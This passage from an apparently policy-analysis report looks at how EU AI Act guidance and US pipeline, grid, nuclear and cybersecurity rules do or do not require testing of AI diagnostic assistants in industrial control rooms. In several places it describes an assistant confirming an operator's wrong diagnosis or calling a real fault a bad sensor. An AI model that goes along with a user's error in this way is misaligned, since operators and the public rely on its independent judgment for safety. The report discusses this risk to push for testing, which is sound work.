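Much depends on whether a diagnostic assistant is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines this as a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Systems used only for user assistance unrelated to safety do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An assistant that helps operators diagnose leaks seems to fit the definition, even if its supplier describes it differently.

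The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued in May before the amendments, leave more doubt. One example, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, counts as high-risk. Another, which warns a grid control centre of an impending outage so that operators can act, does not. One of the Commission's reasons is that a mistaken warning would not itself cause an outage. That is true of false alarms, but a diagnostic assistant can also mistakenly tell operators that a real fault is a bad sensor.

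The draft also leaves out many control rooms where this problem could arise. Its high-risk category excludes oil pipelines, so an assistant at a European counterpart of the Marshall control room would not be high-risk on this ground. The category also excludes chemical plants and the nuclear parts of nuclear power plants. It covers a grid or water company only if the company's government has designated it a critical entity. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that keeping a person in charge does not exempt a system.

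All of this could change. The European Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised final versions by the end of 2026.

If an assistant counts as high-risk, Article 9 of the Act requires testing against metrics set in advance and Article 12 requires automatic logs, in addition to the Article 14 duty about automation bias. Paired tests with a wrong hypothesis would be a sensible way to meet the Article 9 requirement. But a provider could also test only with neutral questions, warn about automation bias in the manual, and argue that it had complied.

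### Pipeline, grid, nuclear and cybersecurity rules

PHMSA's 2009 control room rule requires US pipeline companies to check their displays against field equipment, review their alarms, and use a simulator or tabletop exercises to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions. It was written for SCADA displays and does not mention conversational assistants. A company could meet the training requirement without ever giving its software a controller's wrong diagnosis.

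NERC's operator training standard, PER-005-2, requires some grid operators to practise emergencies with simulation technology, but it covers staff skills, not the behaviour of software they consult. A utility could add an assistant to these exercises at little cost, though the standard doesn't require this.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications in 2024. Stein describes 2025 guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency as covering human factors, explainability and a level of scrutiny that depends on the risk. Both give general advice but do not specify a test. NUREG-0711 comes closest to one, because the NRC wants plants to show that their displays and controls help staff detect errors and recover from them. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a scenario in which the crew starts with the wrong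 diagnosis and consults the assistant. But NUREG-0711 is guidance for reviewers, not a regulation, and this criterion does not require that the assistant hear the crew's diagnosis before giving its own.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles in December 2025 for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep a person in the loop and to prepare for the AI to fail. The advice is voluntary, and a person in the loop is little protection when that person made the mistake and the AI agreed with it.

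Until regulators require such tests, buyers can require them in their contracts. The European Commission points out that companies running critical infrastructure may write the AI Act's requirements into their purchasing contracts. A plant could also set limits on how often the assistant confirms a wrong diagnosis or disputes a correct one, measured on events the supplier has never seen. The contract should also require notice of every model update, early enough for the plant to rerun the tests before the new version reaches the control room.
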